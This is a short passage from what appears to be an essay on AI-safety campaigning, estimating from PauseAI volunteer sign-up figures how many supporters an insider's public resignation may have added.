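Coxon's case gives a very rough idea of how large that influence can be. PauseAI had been getting about 100 volunteers a week, and 681 signed up in the week he resigned. If even a tenth of the extra 581 joined because of his warning, he added about 58 supporters through recruitment alone, more than the break-even point in the example. Most insiders will never resign in public, so their average influence is probably lower, but a campaign can't tell in advance which of the 12 would have done what Coxon did.
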